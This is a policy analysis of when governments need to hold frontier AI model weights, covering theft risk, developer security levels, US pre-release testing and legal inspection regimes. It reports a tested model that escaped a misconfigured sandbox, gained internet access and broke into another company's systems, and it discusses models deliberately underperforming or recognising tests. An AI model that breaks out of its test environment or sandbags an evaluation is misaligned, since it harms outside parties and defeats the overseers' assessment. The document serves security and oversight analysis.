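# Which national-security purposes require a government to hold frontier AI model weights

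## What it means to hold model weights, and when a purpose requires it

A frontier AI model is at least as capable as any other model in existence when its developer builds it. The best known belong to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. During training, the developer's computers process a huge amount of text and other data, gradually adjusting the weights until the model predicts well. The weights contain everything the model has learned to do, from translating Farsi to finding flaws in software.

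A government that wants to use, test or study a frontier AI model can either send requests to machines the developer controls, as any customer does, or obtain a copy of the weights and run the model itself. With its own copy, the government doesn't depend on the developer to run the model, but spies and criminals have one more place to steal it from. Whether that independence is worth the added risk of theft depends on what the government wants the model for.

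The question of whether a government needs to hold a model's weights arises only for closed models. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines these as models that people can reach only through controlled interfaces, and contrasts them with open models, whose weights anyone can download, run, retrain or inspect. A government that wants an open model can download the weights, and guarding its copy achieves nothing because anyone else can download them too.

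### What a copy consists of, and why nobody can reliably recall it

Weights are ordinary computer data. A model with one trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. It takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format for training, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte, which developers use to run models more cheaply. A single drive from an electronics shop can hold any of these files. Sending one terabyte takes a little more than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about thirteen minutes over a ten-gigabit connection.

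*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, treats the size of the file as an advantage for the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) builds on this advantage with a scheme for checking a model's outputs, so that smuggling the weights out undetected would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Such measures work at the point where data leaves a data centre, so they do not help with a copy that the developer has handed over on purpose.

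To run a copy of the weights, rather than just store it, a government needs enough specialised chips to hold the weights in memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights needs thirteen of them, before counting the memory needed to process text. Serving thousands of analysts at once takes many times that number. The government also needs inference software, which spreads the weights over the chips, feeds in requests and collects the answers, and engineers to keep the system working.

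The list is shorter for a thief. RAND names two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model, computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fill). A thief might work out the architecture from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By contrast, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. These prices have changed since, but anyone who holds a copy still avoids most of the expense of having the model.

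RUSI distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model plus its user interface, data pipelines and safety filters. A government that receives only the weights has the model but has to build or buy the rest of the system.

Handing over a copy is also hard to undo. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice that it was made, because the original stays in place. A contract can require a holder to delete its copy, and an inspector can watch someone wipe a drive, but neither can establish that no other copy exists. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a stolen closed model would carry much the same risks as an open one, potentially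 without any of the mitigations, and that the people holding it would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that developers do.

Misuse of remote access is easier to contain than theft of weights, because the developer can shut off remote access but not a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model. They had used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights.

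### Five arrangements, from remote use to full custody

Several arrangements lie between using a model as a customer and owning a copy outright. The table below shows who can do what with the copy the government uses. The developer keeps its own copy in every case. A "holder" is any organisation that has a usable copy on its machines, even if it isn't free to do as it likes with that copy.

| Arrangement | Who can run it | Who can copy it | Who can alter it | Who can switch it off | Holders added |
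|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote black-box access | The developer; government users while the service lasts | The developer and its cloud provider | The developer | The developer and its cloud provider | None |
| Remote white-box access | The developer; government testers, on the developer's machines | The developer and its cloud provider | The developer; testers, within limits it sets | The developer and its cloud provider | None |
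| Contractor-held classified copy | The cloud company; cleared government users | The cloud company, as far as its contracts allow | The developer, through new versions that the cloud company installs | The cloud company; the government, for its own users | One, unless the cloud company already holds the weights |
| Run-only copy on government machines | Government users | Nobody on site, while the protections hold | The developer, by delivering a new version | The government; the developer only if the set-up gives it a key | One |
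| Full custody | The government | The government | The government | The government | At least one |

Under black-box access, the government sees only inputs and outputs. The developer can replace the model between sessions, and the developer or others can end the service. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. A user in an allied country can therefore lose access to a remote service because of either the developer or the US government.

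White-box access lets testers read the model's internal activity while it works, or retrain it slightly (fine-tuning) to find out what a determined user could get from it. The developer only has to give testers access to its own machines, not hand over the weights. This may be awkward for the developer, but it creates no new copies of the weights.

A contractor-held classified copy sits in a data centre that a cloud company runs for the government, behind the same barriers as the government's secrets, so analysts can give it classified documents. The developer's engineers may have neither the clearances nor the connection to see what happens there, so the developer controls the model largely through its contracts and its power to withhold updates. The government also relies on contracts for control, because its users can run the model but the cloud company operates the machines.

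The government owns the machines that hold a run-only copy, as with the OpenAI weights delivered to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear-weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Encryption and restricted interfaces are meant to let users run the model without being able to extract it. This approach seems reasonable, since RAND observes that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so copy-resistant interfaces can protect them. But the government has the hardware in its own building, and RAND's list of attacks includes breaking physical hardware protections. Whether the copy stays run-only therefore depends on how strong the protections are and on the government's willingness not to break them.

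A government with full custody of a model's weights can run, copy, examine and retrain the model, and nobody outside can stop it. However, it gets new versions only if the developer keeps supplying them, which is a real limitation because leading models become outdated within months. Custody also does not give the government the ability to build a successor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind better models, do not come in a single file as weights do. They are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and employees' knowledge.

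### Four purposes and one test

Governments want access to frontier models for four purposes. The first is to assess risks before release, while the developer can still hold the model back or change it. Testers examine what the model can do and how it fails, including whether it can break into computer networks or guide someone through making a pathogen. The second is to use the model for intelligence and military tasks, such as sifting intercepted messages or planning supply routes, often with secret data and sometimes without an outside connection. Third, a government may want to keep access if the developer goes bankrupt, changes hands, withdraws a product or objects to how the government uses it. The fourth is independent research, in which scientists whom the developer neither employs nor directs study how models work, how their safeguards break and whether the developer's claims are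 true.

A government has custody of a model's weights when it holds a copy that it can in practice run, copy, inspect or alter without the developer. A purpose requires custody only if it includes a step that the government cannot carry out, or cannot rely on, under any arrangement short of custody. It helps to judge each purpose separately by this standard, because an agency that obtains a copy for testing could also use it for operations, and a strong case for one purpose can lead people to accept a weak case for another.

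Whether a government can carry out a step is mostly a technical matter. For example, a submarine that must stay silent cannot query a remote server. Reliance concerns steps that work today but that someone else could stop or falsify. Testers who reach a model only through the developer's servers have to trust that they are testing the model the developer will sell. A headquarters that plans with a remote model has to trust that it will still have access next month.

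Under this wording, a purpose requires custody only if at least one of its steps cannot be done under any lesser arrangement. Suppose one step requires changing the model's internals and another requires classified data. Black-box access and a run-only copy don't allow the first step, and remote white-box access doesn't allow the second. No single lesser arrangement covers both steps, but custody is still unnecessary if the government can retrain the model on the developer's machines and then have the resulting model placed in a contractor's classified data centre. Custody becomes necessary only when the same step requires both, for example retraining the model on secret material that the developer and the contractor may not see.

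The test is weakest in its use of the word "rely", because a government could declare that it cannot rely on any private company, and every purpose would then require custody. Such a claim is credible only if the government can say who could interrupt or falsify the step, what harm that would do, and why a lesser remedy, such as a second supplier or a firmer contract, would not be enough. Passing the test shows only that the purpose requires custody. The government still has to judge whether meeting that need is worth the added risk of theft, and it may reasonably decide not to hold the weights.

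Much of the confusion about custody comes from conflating the need for a copy in a certain place with the need for control over it. An intelligence analyst who wants to summarise secret reports needs the model inside a classified network, because the reports may not leave it. The task doesn't require copying or altering the weights, and a contractor can hold them. A safety researcher who wants to remove a model's trained refusals, to study how it behaves without them, needs control over its internals but can exercise it on the developer's premises. A government that wants to keep access against the developer's will needs a copy the developer cannot reach, and some assurance that the software, the contract and the machines' operators will not stop it from using the model. This case is harder to classify, because those needs may or may not amount to full custody.

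An air gap physically separates a network from the internet, so the developer can't see or remotely interrupt a copy of the model on that network. But the air gap doesn't give the network's users the right to open the weights file, and they may also lack the technical means.

### Why the number of holders matters

The weights can be stolen from any organisation that holds a usable copy, and a thief needs only one copy. Suppose each of n holders has the same probability p of losing the weights to theft in a given year, independently of the others. Each holder avoids theft that year with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

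If p is 2%, the risk of theft in one year is 2% with one holder, 5.9% with three and 18.3% with ten. Risk also accumulates over time, so a single holder that keeps the weights for ten years runs the same 18.3% risk, and three holders over five years run a combined risk of 26%. A theft does less harm as newer models overtake the stolen one, which is a reason to worry most about the early months of a model's life, when governments also most want it for testing.

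The 2% is an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate of the true figure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

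The formula has other flaws, the most important being that it treats all holders as equally at risk. When their risks differ, the chance of at least one theft is one minus the product of each holder's chance of staying safe. If a developer has a 2% risk and a government site has a 0.5% risk, the total is 2.49%, compared with 3.96% for two holders at 2%. A government site that is better defended than the developer may therefore add little risk, but it still adds some because the developer keeps its own copy. The total could fall only if the government's copy replaced the developer's, which no government purpose considered here requires.

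Thefts are also not independent. If three holders use the same software with the same undiscovered flaw, and an attacker who can enter one can enter all, the chance of at least one theft is 2%, the same as for a single holder. If thefts never coincide, the chance for ten holders at 2% each is 20%. The true figure for ten holders is between 2% and 20%, and the formula's 18.3% is near the top of that range. But links between holders can raise each holder's risk, because a channel that carries updates from a developer to a government site could also let an intruder in.

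How a government keeps its copy matters as well. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways attackers get round a main security system, and a copy lent to a testing team or a backup made before an upgrade could easily become one. Giving more people access within each holder also adds risk, much as adding holders does. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that RAND made cutting the number of authorised staff a priority. It also cites the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China.

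Finally, the formula counts only theft of the weights file. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models this way since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Limiting the number of holders does nothing to prevent distillation. But unlike theft, distillation doesn't give the rival the original model, and the rival must pay to train a different one.

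### How well the developers guard their own copies

Comparing a government site's security with a developer's requires a way to measure it, and RAND published one in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Then they listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to a military takeover, and estimated how feasible each was for each class. Finally, they defined a security level to match each class.

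Level 1 likely stops amateurs. Level 2 likely stops most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or pick easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly state agencies. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the best of those institutions. In 2024, RAND's researchers thought level 5 could not be reached without help from the national-security community. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

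Developers adopted the scale in their own safety policies, though not always its upper levels. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only level 2 for a model that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The reasoning is that the poorly resourced groups who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For a model that could automate AI research, the framework recommends level 4 but states that the whole frontier field must adopt it, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

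On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at level 3. An earlier commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, had put frontier companies at roughly that level.

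Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair if the rating is meant to be precise, since anonymous sources are weak support for a precise rating. But the company agrees with its critics about the most capable attackers, who matter most here. Faisal writes that in an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer met the bar of protecting against them. In May 2025, Anthropic had already amended its scaling policy so that the security standard for its more dangerous models no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders compromised by a state. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't cover were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state.

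The developers are working on the problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which features both OpenAI and Anthropic, describes AI companies recruiting from the intelligence services. But the agencies themselves may not be safe custodians. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and it cites 2017 newspaper reports about hacking tools that the National Security Agency and the CIA had lost. An air-gapped classified site is probably more secure than a company that must serve millions of customers online, but outsiders can't say how much more, and RAND's list of attacks includes digital entry into air-gapped networks.

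If the developer is indeed the weakest holder, its defences deserve attention before the question of a single government copy. If a developer has a yearly risk of 5% and a government site has 1%, their combined risk is 5.95%. Refusing the government its copy would lower that to 5%, while improving the developer's security until its risk is 3% would lower it to 3.97% with the government copy still in place. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national-security responsibility instead of a private business decision. These figures support their argument, at least while there are few government copies. Ten government sites with a 1% risk each would have a combined risk of 9.6%, about twice the developer's 5%.

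## Testing before release in the United States: CAISI and the National Security Agency

Two US government bodies test frontier models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests under agreements it negotiates with each developer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, gained a formal role in June 2026. Most of their testing needs only remote access. The strongest reason for them to hold a local copy of the weights is to run tests whose questions are secret.

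### What CAISI's agreements provide

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first developers to sign agreements with it, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that these agreements gave CAISI access to major new models before and after public release.

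On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements cover testing before and after release and other research, and they support testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. In June the White House pressed Meta to submit its models too, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

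Other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Testing together could limit how many agencies hold model weights, because they could share one copy instead of each guarding its own.

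The public learns little about the test results. The Congressional Research Service points out that the first two agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, and in June 2026 the press reported that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible.

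### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first is a classified benchmarking process, a standard set of measurements of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

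The second task is to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Trusted partners can get the model well before the public does, although press accounts often describe the access as 30 days before release.

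The order attaches conditions to the access covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. The condition on use matters most if the government receives a copy, because the NSA also hacks foreign networks, and a rule limiting the copy to testing could keep the agency from using it in operations.

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. On paper, a developer can therefore decline to take part, or accept remote testing but refuse to hand over weights. The order creates no power to compel access, although other laws might.

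Critics doubt that the choice is free. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites two events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. These events might make a developer hesitate to refuse if the government demanded its weights, though they don't show that the government has demanded weights from anyone.

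The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's role because the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. If the assessment required a local copy of the weights, one centre could hold it for every agency involved.

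### The unpublished framework and the NSA's wish for "all" models

The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but did not plan to publish it. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit, which Hale (2026) covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

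Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they say it covers only closed frontier models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, though it apparently doesn't clearly define either of the last two terms. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, and reviewers will come from several parts of the administration. During the review, the models would sit in "high-security environments" with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees would have limited access.

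The sources did not explain whose environments or whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the limit to apply to the developer's own staff, who would otherwise use an unreleased model freely. If so, the model could stay on the developer's premises, since there is little reason to limit the developer's staff if the only copy under review is in a government building. If the limit applies to government employees, a government site is more likely, and the government would also hold each submitted model for up to a month.

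Later in August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. "Access" could mean using a company's service, running a version of its model inside a government environment, or receiving a model for security testing. Kosiba also said he wanted to "take advantage" of that access, which sounds more like using the models than assessing them.

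The NSA could try advanced models without the framework. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI were already among the agencies that could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA could not.

The location of the weights during these tests is not public. NIST did not address it when announcing the May agreements, the order does not mention weights, and press accounts of the framework refer only to "high-security environments". Testing in a classified environment could involve a government copy, a contractor's copy or a secure room at the developer. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many more organizations hold weights because of American testing. The number could be zero for all 40 evaluations. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract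 attackers.

### How a capability test works

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. A test of hacking ability illustrates how the steps of testing fit together and how much access to the model each one needs.

Testers begin by writing tasks, preferably with answers they can check. For example, a task might involve breaking into a practice network and reading a string of characters hidden on one of its machines. A good set ranges from beginner exercises to problems that would take an expert weeks, so that the results show at what difficulty the model starts to fail. Testers can write the tasks without any access to the model.

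A model on its own only produces text, so the testers next connect it to a command line through a program called a harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on the practice network and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, perhaps hundreds of times. Because the model and the harness exchange only text, the harness and the practice network can run on the government's machines while the weights stay with the developer.

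The practice network has proved difficult to isolate. Nolan reports that in one test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the testing company Irregular misconfigured the environment, and the model gained internet access and broke into another company's systems. An air gap around the whole test would prevent this, which is an advantage of testing on a closed site. A harness that can reach only the model's servers gives much of the same protection if the testers set it up correctly.

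The testers then run each task many times, because models vary from one attempt to the next. A model with a 5% chance of success on a single attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The last figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can easily retry, and black-box access is enough to measure it if the developer allows that many attempts.

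Scoring is simple when the model has to find a hidden string, and harder when experts judge a written plan. In both cases, the number of attempts limits what testers can conclude. A model that fails all 20 of its attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reducing that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. In AI 800-3, NIST has argued that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results, which would make such limits easier to see.

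To learn how much the safeguards contribute, testers repeat the tasks with the safeguards weakened or removed. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate from the weights, so a developer can switch them off for one account. Weakening or removing refusals that the model learned in training requires a different version of the model. In both cases the testers still see only inputs and outputs, so this is black-box access, but they need the developer's cooperation.

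Testers may fine-tune the model to bring out hidden ability, since a model may refuse a task, perform below its real level or be unused to the format. They train it briefly on examples of similar tasks done well, then run the test again. If its success rate rises from 5% to 40% after a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the ability already, because so little training would rarely teach a difficult skill from nothing. Testers may also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test or is deliberately underperforming.

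Both of these require white-box access, which the developer can provide on its own machines. The testers upload their examples, the developer's computers retrain a separate copy of the model, and the testers put questions to that copy. They depend on the developer to carry out the training as instructed. They may also want to choose the training method, since an interface that offers only one could lead them to underestimate what the model can do.

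| Step | Least access that allows it | What changes if the questions are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Set tasks | None | Only cleared people can write and read them |
| Give the model tools | Black-box | The task text reaches the machine that runs the model |
| Run many attempts | Black-box | That machine processes the secret text every time |
| Score the attempts | Black-box | Testers can score on their own classified machines |
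| Vary the safeguards | Black-box, with versions the developer supplies | Those versions have to run on cleared machines |
| Fine-tune or read internal activity | White-box, possible remotely | The retrained weights may themselves contain secrets |

None of these steps requires the government to hold the model weights if the test questions are ordinary. CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026 and could have run all of them remotely, but whether it did is not public.

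### When the test questions are secret

Some test questions are too sensitive to send to a developer's servers. A thorough test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon compares its answers with real design knowledge, which is secret. A hacking test might use a software flaw that the NSA has found but not disclosed. Encrypting a question in transit does not help, because the developer's machines must decrypt it to answer it. If the machines and the people who run them are not cleared, sending the question amounts to disclosing it. The answers can also be sensitive, because a model might combine public facts into something the government treats as classified.

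Secrecy also helps keep test scores meaningful, because a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. NIST has an unclassified programme designed around this concern. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a closed environment where models are tested on datasets their developers have not seen.

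Testers may therefore have to run the model on a cleared machine to ask it classified questions. This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer tests than it first appears to. The order requires a classified process, which need not mean that every question is classified. If the government wants to keep only the threshold and the scores secret, it can put unclassified questions to a remote model and score the answers on its own network. Testers can also write unclassified substitutes, such as a flaw planted in ordinary software that takes the same skill to find as one the NSA is keeping secret. Performance on a substitute may not carry over to the classified question, and for parts of nuclear weapon design there may be no adequate substitute. Questions without one have to be asked on a cleared machine.

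That machine could belong to the developer. Defence companies routinely employ cleared staff and keep rooms and computers that the government has approved for secret work. An AI developer could build a similar enclave, load a copy of the model and let government testers operate it. The developer already has the weights, so no new party would hold them, but there would be another site to defend.

Clearing the developer's staff would take time. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and many of them would be unlikely to get clearances. An enclave can't be built within a 30-day review, so it would have to exist beforehand. The testers would also need to keep the test questions from the developer's cleared employees, or the test would lose its value for the next model.

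A different kind of enclave relies on hardware. Some chips can encrypt their working memory so that the machine's owner can't read what is being processed. A developer could load its weights into such an enclave and the government could load its questions, and neither would see the other's secret. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from the non-profit OpenMined, describes a first trial. NIST's *Announcement* says that CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on tests in which the data, model or questions must stay confidential. It is much less certain that the government would trust this technology with nuclear secrets on an uncleared company's premises. The technology looks more practical for less sensitive secret questions, such as an unpublished commercial test.

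Having a contractor hold a copy on a classified network is probably the easiest arrangement to scale. A developer that already serves classified customers this way could deliver an unreleased model through the same channel, and government testers would use it like any other model on that network. The developer has to trust the cloud company with a model that nobody outside has seen, but in many cases it has already done so to serve the public, and then the classified copy doesn't give the model to another company.

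Alternatively, the government could take a copy for the length of the test and delete it afterwards. The national laboratories that design nuclear weapons are plausible hosts because they have the classified facilities and expertise, as noted in Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. A test of a hundred tasks, with fifty attempts each and a million tokens per attempt, would use 5 billion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per second running continuously for 30 days. A few racks of current chips at the laboratory could probably handle that.

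Keeping model weights for a shorter time lowers the risk of theft. At a site with a 2% yearly risk, spread evenly over the year, a copy kept for 30 days has a risk of about 0.17%. If the site held ten models a year for 30 days each, the chance of at least one being stolen would be about 1.6%. The benefit is smaller if an intruder is already inside the site and can take the weights on the day they arrive. Deletion is also hard to prove, although a laboratory could destroy the drives in front of the developer's representatives and keep the machines off every outside network.

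All four arrangements allow the model to be tested on the secret questions without giving the government free use of the weights. Even the temporary copy can be restricted so that the government can only run it. Testing on classified questions therefore requires a copy in a particular place, guarded by people with clearances, but it does not require government custody of the weights.

Fine-tuning on secret examples comes closest to an exception. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so if testers train it on secret weapon designs, its weights may become classified. The retrained copy then couldn't be returned to an uncleared developer and would have to stay on the classified site or be destroyed. But a cleared contractor can do the training there on the government's instructions. The government needs to hold the weights itself only if the material is so sensitive that no cleared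 employee of the developer or a contractor may handle it, and the government can't find a substitute for it. Some nuclear and intelligence material may meet both conditions. That would justify a temporary copy at one specialised site, but not giving the NSA every model.

### Checking that the tested model is the released one

A remote tester sends questions to an address and has to rely on the developer's word about which model answers them. The developer might connect the wrong version by mistake, or deliberately connect a weaker one to avoid being designated as the maker of a covered frontier model. It could also provide the right model for testing and change it afterwards.

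A hash, a short string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from a file, helps with part of this. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the developer gives the testers one hash at the time of the test and another at release, the testers can check whether the two files are identical without holding either.

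But a dishonest developer could calculate the hash of one file and serve another. To confirm that the answers come from the hashed file, the testers need attestation, which is hardware-signed proof of what is running. A suitable chip carries a secret key from the factory. When it starts up, it records the hash of the software it loads, and that software records the hash of the weights. The testers send a new random number so that the developer can't replay an old reply. The chip returns the number and the recorded hashes, signed with its secret key. After checking the signature with the manufacturer, the testers encrypt their questions so that only the attested machine can read them.

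The proof is only as reliable as the hardware and software it measures, and the developer could tamper with the chips because they are in its own building. A large model runs on many chips, and all of them need to take part. The proof also shows only whether the model is the same one, while testers often want to know whether a change matters. Compressing a model from two bytes per weight to half a byte changes its hash but may hardly affect its hacking ability. Adding an instruction to the start of every conversation could alter the model's behaviour without changing the hash of its weights. The developer would therefore have to supply hashes for each released version and for the surrounding software.

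Testers who have a local copy of the model can calculate the file's hash themselves, so they know exactly what they tested. They still can't tell whether the developer later offers the same model to the public, because the public model runs on the developer's machines. To check, they would need attestation of the public service, or at least some way to compare its behaviour with that of their copy.

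Testers could make a cruder check over remote access by repeating part of the test after release, and CAISI's agreements already allow assessment after release. If the tested and released versions each make 200 attempts and succeed about 40% of the time, a gap of less than ten percentage points could easily be chance. The check would therefore detect the substitution of a much weaker model but might miss a modest improvement. Testers would also need to run both versions with the same safeguards, because otherwise the results would also reflect the difference in safeguards.

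A model is likely to change after the government reviews it, because developers spend weeks preparing a trained model for the public. OpenAI released its o3 model four months after announcing it, as the America First Policy Institute notes. Asking for versions close to release, as officials reportedly did in August, reduces the difference between the tested model and the public one. It also delays the government's first look at a model that the developer's staff may have been using for months. The institute estimates that models available only inside the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. It wants developers to disclose any model that matches or exceeds their best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. The government could test such a model remotely too, but it would first have to know that the model exists, and holding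 the weights of an earlier model would not help it find out.

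## Three legal designs for inspecting a model

CAISI and the NSA depend on the developer's consent, because Executive Order 14409 gives them no power to compel access. Three other legal designs give inspectors a right to examine a model. A bill in the US Senate would let the Energy Department demand the weights. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order whatever access an evaluation needs. An American proposal from November 2026 would station federal examiners inside the companies. All three are meant for assessing risk, but only the Senate bill would make holding a copy of the weights a routine part of that work.

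### The Senate bill: weights on request

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a seven-year testing programme in the Energy Department for any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in ten months. A developer's duties would begin when it takes steps to start such a training run, so the department could ask for a model long before its release.

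Section 4 requires each developer to take part and to provide, on request, "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". These may include the underlying code, the training data, "model weights or other adjustable parameters", the software that runs the model, and details of its training and architecture. If the department obtained all of these, it would have full custody of the model. The only limit on a request is that the materials be "necessary". A developer could argue that the department doesn't need the weights for a test that works remotely, but a developer that lost this argument could owe at least $1 million for each day it had refused.

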